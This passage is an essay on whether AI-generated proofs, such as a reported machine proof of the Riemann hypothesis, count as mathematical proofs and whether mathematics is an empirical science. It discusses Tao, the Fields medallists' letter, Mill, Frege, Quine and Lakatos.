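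Nesterov compares the same change to the history of computing. In the years when Hilbert defined formal proof, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined what it means for a function to be computable. At first, programmers wrote procedures they understood. Now people run neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess or recognize cats, although nobody can explain the chess insight or the difference between a cat and a dog from the numbers inside them. People still call these networks programs because they run. If proofs change in the same way, anything a checker accepts will count as a proof.

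Comparing formal proofs to cat recognisers and chess programs is unfair to the proofs in one respect, because people trust a cat recogniser only for its track record, while a proof checker goes through every step. The comparison also understates the problem of not understanding a proof, because a chess program that wins has done all that its owner asked. Thurston's complaint is like that of a player who wants to get better at chess and can't find out why the program's move was good.

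### Correctness and epistemic value

James Owen Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, argue against treating formal proof as the ideal. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, they call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. They say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs, which include more than justifying beliefs. They argue that a proof can have either property without the other.

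Weatherall and Wolfson support the claim that correctness is not enough with a thought experiment that Yehuda Rav published in 1999, in which an oracle tells mathematicians whether any statement is true or false. Rav thought this would fulfil the dreams of formalists but doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. The chessboard search is a smaller example, since it is correct but doesn't help with the next board. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that many people who regard formal proof as the standard would agree that correctness is not enough.

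An oracle gives one-word answers, though, while Alpöge released every step of an argument, and Axiom soon extended its method. Rav expected the search for proofs to establish links between theories, among other benefits, and AI proofs have begun to do so. The number theorist Alexander Dunn told Quanta Magazine that the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Weatherall and Wolfson, presenting Rav's argument, add that automated theorem provers cannot have new ideas. That was a fair description of older programs, but it doesn't fit Alpöge's proof, whose decisive idea he credited to Claude.

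Weatherall and Wolfson support the claim that correctness is not needed by pointing to failed proofs that turned out to be exceptionally valuable. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem was indeed valuable. His colour swaps helped later provers of that theorem and let Heawood prove in 1890 that five colours are enough for any map.

But most of that value came from the parts Kempe got right. When Heawood exposed the error, the four-colour theorem became a conjecture again, even though Kempe's attempt had been fruitful. Correctness does seem necessary for establishing that a statement is true.

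Weatherall and Wolfson expect to be accused of changing the subject from justification to other virtues. They answer that even justification doesn't come from formal proof. Logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments mathematicians already accepted, so the fact that a good argument can be formalised shows only that the logicians succeeded. This is convincing for Euclid's proof about odd numbers, which people rightly accepted for two thousand years before formal systems existed. But nobody had an informal argument for the Riemann theorem that other experts had accepted, and people came to believe it because of the formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson can treat this as an exception, since they say only that formal proofs *generally* don't provide the justification, but it is the case that set off the present argument.

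### What solving problems used to bring with it

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis gives an example of how small a part of the work a proof can be. He regards Theorem 0.5, from his preprint on objects called Garside categories, as his second-best result. Once he had the right definitions, he knew that the theorem was true and that proving it would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and inventing the concepts needed to state it. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but other mathematicians used its concepts in a 700-page book, and he used one of its definitions to solve a well-known problem in his field.

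If Bessis is right that people build mostly on concepts, a proof that introduces none gives them less to build on. He also thinks he removed the incentive for anyone else to write up what he considers his best theorem, because he announced it in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote it up himself. An AI company that announces hundreds of theorems without readable proofs could remove that incentive on a much larger scale.

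*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published on 11 September 2026, repeatedly raises this worry about incentives. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will damage the conditions that produce new ideas. They add that ideas conceived by AI would never become fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them.

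Tao explained in his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, two months before, how the proxy stops working. He quoted Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, and applied it by revising a goal several times:

1. Suppose the goal is to solve as many open problems as possible. People will then send in a great many wrong solutions.
2. Suppose the solutions must also be verified. An AI system can then produce a long, correct proof that nobody understands.
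3. Suppose the proofs must also be clearly written. Other mathematicians may still ignore them.
4. Suppose mathematicians must also digest the results and use them. The results may still not reach the form in which students should learn them.
5. So the goal must include working each result into the established theory of its field.

Tao believes that optimising a proof for readability can spoil it. An author who struggled with a step tends to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, from which the reader can tell where to slow down. An AI system can remove these traces and leave a text that reads easily but is hard to learn from. Tao gives the example of a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao had covered in frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. Klowden and Tao similarly warn that systems trained only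 for formal correctness can produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written but lack the cues that experts use to judge an argument.

Tao therefore proposes a strict rule that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. That word is odd, because such a proof has no missing steps. The rule makes sense for journals, which have few referees and give credit to authors. Alpöge's release would have broken it, since he had not mastered large parts of the argument. But if he had withheld his files until he mastered them, nobody else could have started trying to understand them.

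Mathematicians also disagree about the aim of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a range of attitudes, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means to understanding. Gowers, a Fields medallist, worried that the letter told a large share of mathematicians, including him, that their temperament was wrong.

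He agrees with the medallists that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began listing the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He discovered "purely empirically" that the same procedure on nth powers always ends in the constant 1 × 2 × … × n. This didn't help him prove Fermat's theorem, but he later understood polynomials much better than he otherwise would have. A child who could ask a machine for the proof might never try working out these differences.

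Siddhartha Gadgil is blunter in *Mathematics as Natural Science in the Era of AI*. He calls it absurd to assume as an axiom that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, and says that he, at least, disagrees. He cares more about advancing scientific knowledge, and people who apply a theorem need its statement and conditions rather than the details of its proof. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that mathematicians routinely invoke theorems they haven't fully understood.

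Gadgil considers the matter subjective, which seems roughly right and limits the force of the objection. More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' statement by 16 September. This is good evidence of what many mathematicians want from their subject, but it doesn't show that someone who wants something else, such as a reliable theorem about plasmas, is mistaken about what mathematics is.

### Explaining a machine proof afterwards

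M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He agrees with the medallists about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) doesn't depend on that assumption. It argues that mathematicians should accept a machine proof only once they have the explanation. Whether that is reasonable depends on what "accept" means. Textbook authors should certainly wait, but it is harder to see why someone with good grounds for believing a theorem should put off believing it.

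Evidence already supports Doğan's view. Tao reports on First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and had experts referee the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Tao still finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. Li and colleagues suggest that the habit of building from the ground up, which they found in proofs of Euclid's propositions, may contribute to this. They also think that readers who know about the habit can learn to expect it, much as they get used to an author's style.

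Human experts have also made sense of a machine proof. OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, among 377 results. Within two weeks, Quanta Magazine reported that number theorists were beginning to understand it. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had an advantage, because the proof relied partly on techniques they had pioneered. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gowers and another mathematician, Scott Armstrong, think that understanding, which used to come before the proof, will now come after it.

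The same process has begun for the Riemann hypothesis. Three days after his announcement, Alpöge admitted that the figure of 250,000 pages for his unpublished draft had been a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft has about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of them to prove unnecessary. Unlike Bessis's slide, his announcement did not destroy the incentive to explain the theorem, since Rubinstein and Adriazola released AI-assisted accounts within days. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre to hear him, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

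In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador used software to map which fields of mathematics the proof draws on. He says he is not a mathematician and that the map came entirely from automatic analysis, so it is a rough guide at best. He also reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. By Bessis's standard this is disappointing, because it would mean fewer new concepts to build on. But it should also make the proof easier to explain, since experts already know the mathematics it uses.

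An explanation may not always follow a proof. The four-colour theorem still lacks one after fifty years, and most machine-proved theorems will attract far less effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that when checking a derivation takes no effort, the work shifts to judging whether the formal statement means what people intended and whether the result matters. Only qualified readers can do that, and better software doesn't produce more of them. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) also warns that administrators may see proofs being generated and checked automatically and decide that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension.

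### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute becomes easier to follow if we ask separately whether a statement is true, whether an argument for it is a proof, and whether the argument is worth having. The answers vary independently:

| Argument | Is the statement true? | Is the argument a proof? | What did people gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's colour swaps, 1879 | yes | no | a method that later proofs kept |
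| Search of the cut chessboard | yes | yes, if the program missed nothing | the answer for one board |
| Counting the board's colours | yes | yes | the answer for many boards, and the reason |
| The Riemann proof in late November | yes | yes by Hilbert's definition, no if a proof must be intelligible | the theorem, and a method that few people could follow |

People can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the Riemann proof counts as a proof, because that depends mostly on how they define the word. The proof's value depends partly on earlier results. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. If so, the full theorem adds less as a tool than its fame suggests, and more of its value must come from what people learn by understanding the proof.

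Neither answer decides whether mathematics is becoming empirical, which depends on how people know its statements are true. Someone who works out a tedious sum in her head can gain a priori knowledge that nobody wants. Gauss's tables of primes were very valuable even though they were evidence and not proof. The medallists could be right about all the harm they fear without mathematics moving any closer to natural science. But the questions affect each other over time, because people will work through a machine proof, and stop depending on the checker's report, only if they think the theorem is worth understanding.

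## Whether mathematics was an empirical science all along

A person who works through every line of the Riemann proof no longer depends on a checker's report, but she still has to accept some axioms and rules of inference. If people can know those only from experience, then every theorem rests on experience, including the one about odd numbers, and mathematics was an empirical science long before computers. John Stuart Mill argued for roughly this view in *A System of Logic* in 1843, and it still has defenders. Davis (2018) argues in *Pragmatic platonism* that all mathematical knowledge is empirical to a greater or lesser extent.

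### Mill on lines and pebbles

Mill started with geometry. One of its axioms was that two straight lines cannot enclose a space, because they keep moving apart after they cross. His opponent William Whewell thought observation might suggest this axiom, but that anyone who understands it can see that it must be true. Mill replied that we also see it confirmed almost every time we look at two crossing lines. That evidence would be enough for any other law of nature, so he thought Whewell had to show that we have a second source of knowledge.

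Whewell argued that we can recognise the axiom as true just by picturing the lines. Mill answered that we trust such pictures because long experience has taught us that they resemble real lines. Whewell also argued that we can't conceive of the axiom being false. Mill answered that what people can conceive depends on what they are used to. Educated people had once found it inconceivable that anyone could live on the opposite side of the earth. Whewell himself was an even better example, because he wrote as if nobody could conceive of elements combining except in fixed proportions, which chemists had only recently discovered by laborious experiments.

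Mill then extended the argument to arithmetic:

1. Every number is a number of something, such as ten bodies or ten beats of the pulse.
2. "Three is two and one" looks like a definition, but it also asserts a fact: we can separate a group of three things into a pair and a single thing.
3. We know this fact because we have seen and handled such groups since childhood.
4. We also learn from experience the general laws we calculate with, such as that equals added to equals make equals.
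5. So arithmetic consists of generalisations from experience.

On this view, arithmetic seems more certain than other sciences because its laws apply to things of every kind and nobody has ever met an exception. Mill accepted that mathematicians reason deductively, but he held that deduction guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the starting points. He asked how people know the starting points are true.

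### Frege's replies to Mill

Gottlob Frege attacked this account in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* in 1884. He asked what observed fact the definition of 777,864 could assert. If every number had its own physical fact, he argued, anyone who calculates with nine-figure numbers would have to be credited with great knowledge of nature. Zero is even harder for Mill to explain because, as Frege wrote, nobody "has ever seen or touched 0 pebbles" (English translation quoted by Encyclopedia.pub).

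Mill could answer that only the small numbers depend on observed facts, and that people build the larger numbers from the small ones. Frege replied that if we can define 11 as 10 + 1 without having seen eleven things, we can define 2 as 1 + 1 in the same way. He also pointed out that some groups of three can't be physically separated, such as three strokes of a clock or the tastes sweet, sour and bitter.

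Frege then examined how people prove a simple sum. He took a proof of Leibniz's, which defines 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, and put back the brackets that Leibniz had left out:

> 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

Three of the four steps only apply a definition. The second step moves the brackets, which requires the general law that a + (b + c) always equals (a + b) + c. Leibniz overlooked this law, and so did Mill in a similar proof that 5 + 2 = 7. The proof never uses an observation of four things. Mill's view of the sum therefore depends on whether people know the general law from experience.

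Frege thought Mill had confused the laws of arithmetic with their applications. Two quarts of liquid added to two quarts may or may not make four, but that is a question for chemistry, and the answer doesn't affect the sum 2 + 2 = 4. He also argued that induction can't be the source of arithmetic, because it only makes conclusions probable and nobody can work out probabilities without arithmetic. This argument is weaker, since a child can learn from experience that fire burns without calculating anything.

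Frege granted that people might never have thought of arithmetic without their senses. But if that made arithmetic empirical, he said, Baron Munchausen's tall tales would be empirical too, because their author must have observed a good deal to invent them.

The examples of zero and large numbers seem decisive against Mill's account of individual numbers. Frege's case about the general laws was incomplete until he could show where they come from, if not from experience. He hoped to derive them from logic alone, and the failure of that project later gave empiricists a new argument.

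### When a count seems to refute arithmetic

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer imagined counting what he had taken to be five pairs of objects and finding only nine. We would say that there had not been five pairs, that someone had removed an object, that two objects had merged, or that Ayer had miscounted. Nobody would conclude that twice five is sometimes nine. Carl Hempel gave a similar example in 1945. Someone puts three microbes on a slide, adds two more and counts six. She will decide that she miscounted or that a microbe has divided.

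Ayer and Hempel concluded that arithmetic doesn't rest on observation, since we would let no observation count against it. Hempel thought mathematics was as certain as "All bachelors are unmarried" because both are true by virtue of what their words mean. In a passage on the quotation site Today in Science History, he calls mathematical propositions "devoid of all factual content".

However, people also protect laws they did learn from experience. If an inventor demonstrates a machine that seems to give out more energy than it takes in, physicists look for a hidden battery. Mill's defenders could say that the laws of arithmetic are just the best protected of these.

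If enough such machines survived enough inspections, physicists would eventually change their minds. But observation seems unable to refute that two and two are four, because people need this fact to describe what they observe. Suppose that whenever anyone put two pebbles next to two others, there turned out to be five. People would have discovered a strange law about pebbles, that an extra one appears each time, and they could call it extra only because they knew that two and two are four.

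Mill's example, the axiom that two straight lines cannot enclose a space, turned out differently. Hempel distinguished pure geometry, the study of what follows from a set of axioms, from physical geometry, the study of which axioms are true of actual space. Since 1979 astronomers have found quasars whose light reaches the earth by paths on both sides of a galaxy. If light takes the straightest paths there are, two of these paths can enclose a space. Mill was therefore right that observation can support or refute the axiom as a description of physical space, although he expected only support. In pure geometry, Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms.

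The appeal to the meanings of words is less convincing for other parts of mathematics. One of the usual axioms of set theory is that an infinite set exists, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "set" could guarantee that. W. V. Quine rejected the whole approach in 1951, denying that anyone could draw a sharp line between statements true because of their meaning and statements true because of the facts.

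### Evidence from physics

Quine's alternative was **holism**, the view that we test our beliefs as a group against observation, including mathematical ones. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. His calculation combined Newton's law of gravitation, records of Uranus's position and calculus. A serious mistake in any of these would probably have spoiled the prediction. A holist concludes that finding Neptune was evidence for all three, including calculus.

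Quine and Hilary Putnam used the role of mathematics in science to argue that mathematical objects exist. The argument, which is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, goes like this:

1. We should believe in the things that our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Those theories cannot do without mathematical objects such as numbers and functions. It is hard to imagine how physicists could even state general relativity without them.
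3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

This conclusion is about what exists, and holism adds a claim about knowledge, that the observations supporting physics also support the mathematics in it. If that is right, mathematics is empirical in the full sense. Quine could also explain why scientists never seem to blame arithmetic when a prediction fails. Changing arithmetic would force them to revise nearly everything else they believe, so they look for a less drastic change.

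Elliott Sober objected that experiments do not test mathematics at all. In his view, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if the first makes the observation more probable. Let N and E be Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, and let M be the mathematics that both of them use. An observation O supports Einstein's theory if

> P(O given E and M) > P(O given N and M)

where P stands for probability. M is on both sides, so the comparison gives no reason to believe or disbelieve it. Einstein's theory, for example, accounts for the extra shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's left unexplained. This was good evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's, but it was not evidence for calculus over some rival to calculus. The philosopher Jörgen Sjögren calls holism the weakest part of Quine and Putnam's argument for a similar reason. Scientists often confirm or refute a theory,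 he observes, without affecting its mathematics at all.

Colyvan (1999), in *Contrastive Empiricism and Indispensability*, defends Quine and Putnam against Sober. One possible defence is that rival theories often share physical assumptions too. All chemists now assume that atoms exist, so no current dispute in chemistry tests that assumption, yet the evidence for atoms is excellent. But serious opponents once denied that atoms exist, and experiments in the early twentieth century convinced most of them. Nobody has compared ordinary arithmetic with a rival arithmetic in this way, and the five pebbles example suggests that nobody could. So Sober's objection seems right about arithmetic, the part of mathematics that matters most here.

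Charles Parsons objected instead that if the evidence for 7 + 5 = 12 came from physics, the sum should feel like part of a well-supported theory, but it is obvious. Quine's defenders can say that it seems obvious because so many of our other beliefs depend on it. That doesn't explain why it is obvious to a child, who has no idea how much depends on it. Mill's account explains this more easily, since children do handle pebbles, but it is open to Frege's objections.

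Penelope Maddy, who had earlier defended the view that sets really exist, argued against holism that scientists do not give every part of a successful theory the same credit. By the late nineteenth century, chemists relied heavily on atoms, yet some scientists would not believe in them until there was more direct evidence. Physicists who study waves often treat the sea as infinitely deep, but nobody concludes from a successful calculation that it is.

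Mathematicians do not wait for results from physics either. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite collection is larger than the collection of whole numbers but smaller than the collection of points on a line. The usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it, so set theorists have looked for new axioms that would settle it. In practice they argue about which axioms give a better theory of sets. They do not first try to find out whether physical space is continuous or made of tiny grains, as they should if physics were the evidence for mathematics.

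Maddy concludes that holism conflicts with Quine's other main principle, naturalism, the principle that philosophers should rely on the methods of science and not on some higher standard of their own (Anderson, *Indispensability and Naturalism*, 2001). Colyvan replies that she misunderstands naturalism. Even if he is right about Quine, her examples are good evidence of what mathematicians count as a reason.

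Physics could support only the mathematics that physicists use, directly or indirectly. Quine accepted this and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, regarded the highest parts of set theory as "mathematical recreation". He included inaccessible cardinals among those parts. These are enormous infinite sizes, and the consistency proof for the con-leche checker relies on them. So even if Quine's argument worked, it would not support one of the assumptions behind people's confidence in Lean.

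### Testing axioms by their consequences

Putnam had a second argument, which does not depend on physics. *Putnam and the Indispensability of Mathematics* (Bueno, 2013) distinguishes it from the first. In *What is Mathematical Truth?*, Putnam (1975) calls some methods in mathematics **quasi-empirical**, meaning that mathematicians test an idea by its consequences, much as scientists test a theory. For example, mathematicians treated the points on a line as numbers long before anyone could define all the numbers they needed. He thinks they would have kept calculus even if nobody had ever found a rigorous basis for it.

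Putnam also discusses a probability argument that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. The argument treats the two numbers' chances of being prime as roughly independent. The density he gives implies about 6,250 such pairs below a million, but there are 8,169. The independence assumption is therefore fairly inaccurate, although the argument's conclusion may still hold.

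His best example is the axiom of choice, a version of which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo defended it against Giuseppe Peano, who had complained that Zermelo could not prove it. Zermelo replied that Peano could not prove his own axioms either. Mathematicians had been using choice successfully for years, and Zermelo listed theorems that he thought they could not prove without it, so that critics could judge whether it was "necessary for science".

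The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the most general account of mathematics as quasi-empirical. Shi (2022), in *The Quasi-Empirical Epistemology of Mathematics*, explains his contrast between two ways of justifying a theory. In a "Euclidean" theory, people start with axioms they cannot doubt and derive theorems that must therefore be true. In a quasi-empirical theory, they are more confident of some consequences than of the axioms, and if a consequence turns out to be false, at least one axiom must be false too.

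Bertrand Russell's discovery of 1901 is the standard case. Frege's system, which was supposed to derive arithmetic from logic, implied that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Russell derived a contradiction:

1. Take the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. Let R be the set of everything with this property.
2. If R is a member of itself, it lacks the property, so it is not a member of R.
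3. If R is not a member of itself, it has the property, so it is a member of R.
4. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so there is no such set as R.

Russell told Frege about the problem in 1902. Frege had warned in the preface to his 1884 book that mathematicians who trust a definition only because it has not yet led to a contradiction have merely empirical certainty, and must be prepared for a contradiction that brings down the whole building. Zermelo later replaced the faulty principle with a weaker one, which lets us use a property only to pick out members of a set we already have.

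Axioms can also fail without contradicting one another. On a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, adding 2 and 2 gives 1. Axioms for this clock are consistent, but if someone proposed them for ordinary whole numbers, we would reject them because 2 + 2 is 4. Lakatos held that in cases like this, informal mathematics has refuted a formal theory. Russell came to a similar view of his own work. He and Alfred North Whitehead needed hundreds of pages to derive 1 + 1 = 2 from logical principles, but everyone already believed it. Russell thought the sum supported the principles, just as successful predictions support Maxwell's equations in physics.

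Shi objects that contradictions don't always force mathematicians to give up an axiom. Some logicians keep the principle that produced Russell's paradox and change the rules of logic, so that a contradiction no longer implies every other statement. This is a good reason not to say the paradox alone refuted the principle. But these logicians still had to revise their logic because of a consequence of the principle, which is most of what Lakatos claimed.

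Her other objection is more damaging. If 2 + 2 = 4 can refute a set of axioms, we must know that 2 + 2 = 4 independently of those axioms, and she finds no satisfactory account of how. She concludes that mathematicians choose axioms for their practical advantages, and that several incompatible systems may be equally legitimate. Whether or not she is right, an empiricist still has to explain how Russell could refute Frege's principle by reasoning alone. Lakatos's prefix "quasi" is therefore important, because his account describes the direction in which people test a theory and leaves open whether the test uses the senses.

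### Gödel on fruitful axioms

Kurt Gödel made the same comparison with physics, although he was not an empiricist. He thought people have something like a perception of mathematical objects, which makes some axioms seem forced on them. But in a 1947 essay he described a second way to support an axiom. Even if an axiom did not seem obvious, it might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it in the same sense as a well-established physical theory.

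He later explained that a verifiable consequence is one that mathematicians can also prove without the new axiom, but with more difficulty. An example comes from the theory of infinite games. Two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance determines which infinite sequences are wins for the first player. In 1970 Donald Martin proved that, for a very large class of rules, one of the players has a winning strategy. His proof assumed that there is a "measurable" cardinal, an infinite size far beyond the smallest inaccessible one. Five years later he proved the result for an important part of that class, the Borel games, using only the usual axioms.

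This looks very much like a successful prediction. The stronger axiom implied a result about Borel games, and Martin then proved it from the weaker axioms. A false axiom can have true consequences, so the success doesn't prove that measurable cardinals exist, just as one accurate forecast doesn't prove a physical theory. But Martin confirmed the prediction with a proof rather than by observing games, which nobody could have played to the end.

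### From axioms to theorems

Defenders of the traditional view can accept all this and still answer that people can know by reasoning alone that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms. They could give Asvin G the same answer. Mill agreed that conclusions reached this way are certain if the axioms are true.

A follower of Lakatos can reply that people want to know more than that. They want to know that the zeros really are on the line, and if the axioms have only quasi-empirical support, then so does that conclusion. This is a fair reply, but the Riemann hypothesis needs less from the axioms than one might expect:

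1. If the hypothesis is false, some zero is off the line, and a long enough calculation could confirm that it is.
2. The axioms are strong enough to carry out any finite calculation, so they would then prove that the hypothesis is false.
3. But we already have a proof from the same axioms that it is true.
4. So if the hypothesis is false, the axioms contradict one another.

We can therefore believe the hypothesis without believing that infinite sets exist or that the axiom of choice is true. We only need the axioms to be consistent. The argument works because a finite calculation could verify any counterexample to the hypothesis. It does not work for statements such as the continuum hypothesis, which has no counterexamples that a calculation could find.

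Belief in consistency does seem to rest partly on experience, as Asvin G argued, but mathematicians have another reason too. They usually picture sets as built in stages, each from members that already exist. No set in this picture is a member of itself, so Russell's set R, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, would have to contain every set. But there is no stage at which all sets have been built, so R is never formed and Russell's contradiction does not arise. This explanation does not come from observation, though it falls short of a proof of consistency.

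### Gadgil's case for mathematics as natural science

Siddhartha Gadgil's *Mathematics as Natural Science in the Era of AI* revives the empirical view for the present. He counts as natural science whatever people have verified by experiment or observation, and he includes much of engineering. His argument is simple:

1. Mathematicians do not pick axioms and rules of deduction at random. They choose them carefully to model nature.
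2. Scientists and engineers use these rules to make predictions and design devices.
3. Each time a prediction comes true or a device works, the rules pass an empirical test.
4. They have passed an enormous number of such tests, so the foundations of mathematics belong to natural science.

This improves on Mill, because the successes support the rules as a whole and no number needs a physical fact of its own. Gadgil also accounts for mathematics remote from any application by describing a tower of abstractions. People notice that 3 + 4 = 7 holds for both sheep and windmills, and at a higher level that the same theory of symmetry applies in many fields. He thinks a theorem far from any application can still be valuable if it is deep enough to make up for the distance. But this is a view about which theorems are worth having, and it gives no further reason to think that people know them by observation.

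Sober's objection applies to step 3. If a bridge collapses, engineers examine the steel, the load and their calculations, but they do not suspect the rules of logic. If no failure would count against the rules, it is hard to see why each success should count in their favour.

Gadgil could answer that very bad rules would cause noticeable failures. If engineers accepted any argument of the form "if the steel is sound, the bridge will stand; the bridge is standing; so the steel is sound", they would pass a lot of bad steel, and more bridges would fall. The success of engineering is therefore evidence against grossly faulty rules, but it isn't evidence for one system of rules over another when both agree about every bridge. Constructive mathematicians, for example, accept a proof that something exists only if it shows how to find the thing. Errett Bishop, a leading constructivist, said in the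 discussion after Putnam's talk that mathematics applies to physics only to the extent that it is constructive. If he was right, no working device is evidence for Lean's axiom of choice.

Gadgil's forecast about AI is more persuasive than his argument about foundations, and does not depend on that argument. Engineers usually test a program or a chip by running it on many inputs. They could try to prove that it always meets its specification, but such proofs are long and tedious. AI systems that write formal proofs make this work much easier, so engineers can increasingly replace tests with proofs that cover every input. Gadgil also hopes for more complete mathematical theories in other fields, from protein folding to the plasmas in fusion reactors.

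If this happens, proofs will replace some experiments, and parts of engineering will become more like mathematics. People will still need experiments to check that the equations describe the plasma. Gadgil accepts this. He thinks mathematics is useful partly because it separates the assumptions, which people must test, from the deductions, which they can prove.

### What AI adds to the older arguments

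Unlike Tymoczko's argument, which was about a particular use of computers, these arguments don't depend on who finds a proof or how anyone checks it. If one of them succeeds, mathematics was already like a natural science in 1843, so AI cannot have turned it into one.

If the older arguments that mathematics is empirical fail, AI does not make them any stronger. The Riemann proof doesn't show that children learn sums from pebbles, and it doesn't give physicists a rival arithmetic to test. It uses axioms that mathematicians had accepted before AI could prove anything of interest. Someone who was unconvinced by Quine's argument in 2020 has learned nothing since then that should change her mind.

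AI could still increase the part of mathematics that has quasi-empirical support. If AI systems prove theorems much faster than people do and never reach a contradiction, the evidence that the axioms are consistent will grow. Researchers could also use AI to look for contradictions in the stronger axioms, as Daniel Selsam used it to look for bugs in Lean's kernel. If they found a contradiction in the theory of inaccessible cardinals, set theorists would have to revise that theory, as Zermelo revised Frege's.

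AI systems might also find many attractive theorems that follow from some new axiom and from nothing weaker. Mathematicians would then have to decide whether these theorems are a good enough reason to accept the axiom. Gödel thought that an axiom's consequences could justify accepting it. More of mathematics would depend on judgements like those physicists make about their theories, although the evidence for the axiom would still consist of proofs.
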